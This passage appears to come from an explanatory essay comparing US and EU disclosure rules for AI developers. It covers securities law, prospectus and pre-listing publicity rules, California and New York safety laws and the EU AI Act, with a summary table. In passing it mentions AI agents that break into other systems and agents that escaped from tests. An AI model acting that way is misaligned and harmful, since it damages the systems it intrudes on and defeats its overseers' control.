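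Warning that something could happen doesn't protect a company that knows it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of its users' data as only a possibility after learning that Cambridge Analytica had obtained some of that data. An AI company would face the same problem if it warned that its agents "could" break into other systems when it knew they already had.

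This liability makes a prospectus a useful check on a company's other statements. Zvi's *AI #192* notes that Anthropic's message to investors differed from what it said elsewhere. A difference in tone is normal, since investors want to know about profits, but if the statements contradicted each other on a fact, regulators would have reason to ask which was true.

The law also limits promotion before a share sale, even if the promotion is accurate. A company may not offer shares until it has publicly filed its prospectus, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include interviews that create interest in the shares. After *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 listing, Google added the text to its prospectus so that it carried the same legal responsibility as the rest of the document.

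An exception for short factual notices allowed Anthropic to announce in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft. Another exception allowed it to keep giving customers the kind of factual product information it had always published, so the rule didn't require it to stop launching models. Critics called its warnings that summer pre-listing marketing, but the rule restricts such marketing only if it amounts to offering shares.

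Restrictions on publicity can also leave the public less informed than wealthy investors. A company may discuss a possible share sale with large institutions before filing publicly. Once it is listed, the SEC's Regulation FD generally requires it to disclose publicly any important information it gives to selected investors. A listed lab would therefore find it harder to keep an impressive model secret while privately using it to attract money.

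### Where a developer may say little

The European Union's AI Act instead lets officials question developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether an accidental connection to the internet counts as such testing.

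| Rule | Overclaiming | Understatement | Silence | Where a developer may say little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Covered | Rarely covered, unless it hides a fault or danger | Covered only if it makes other statements misleading | Abilities it doesn't advertise |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Covered if knowing or reckless | Covered if knowing or reckless | Not covered by itself | Subjects it hasn't discussed, unless another rule requires disclosure |
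| Prospectus rules | Covered | Covered | Covered for required facts | Facts that would not matter to investors |
| Limits on publicity before a listing | Covered if it promotes the shares, as is accurate promotion | Covered only if it promotes the shares | Not covered | Almost everything until the public filing |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered if about catastrophic risk or safeguards | Covered if about catastrophic risk | Covered for required documents and serious incidents | Ordinary abilities and justified redactions |
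| EU AI Act | Covered in answers to the Commission | Covered in answers to the Commission | Covered after a request or a serious incident | Most public statements about ability |

None of these rules requires publicity, so Heron's developer could publish the required documents without demonstrations, interviews or advertisements. It could also keep Heron for its own programmers and tell the public nothing about what the model can do. If it were a large frontier developer, California would require it to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of such models. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials could learn of a danger that the public and outside researchers didn't know about.
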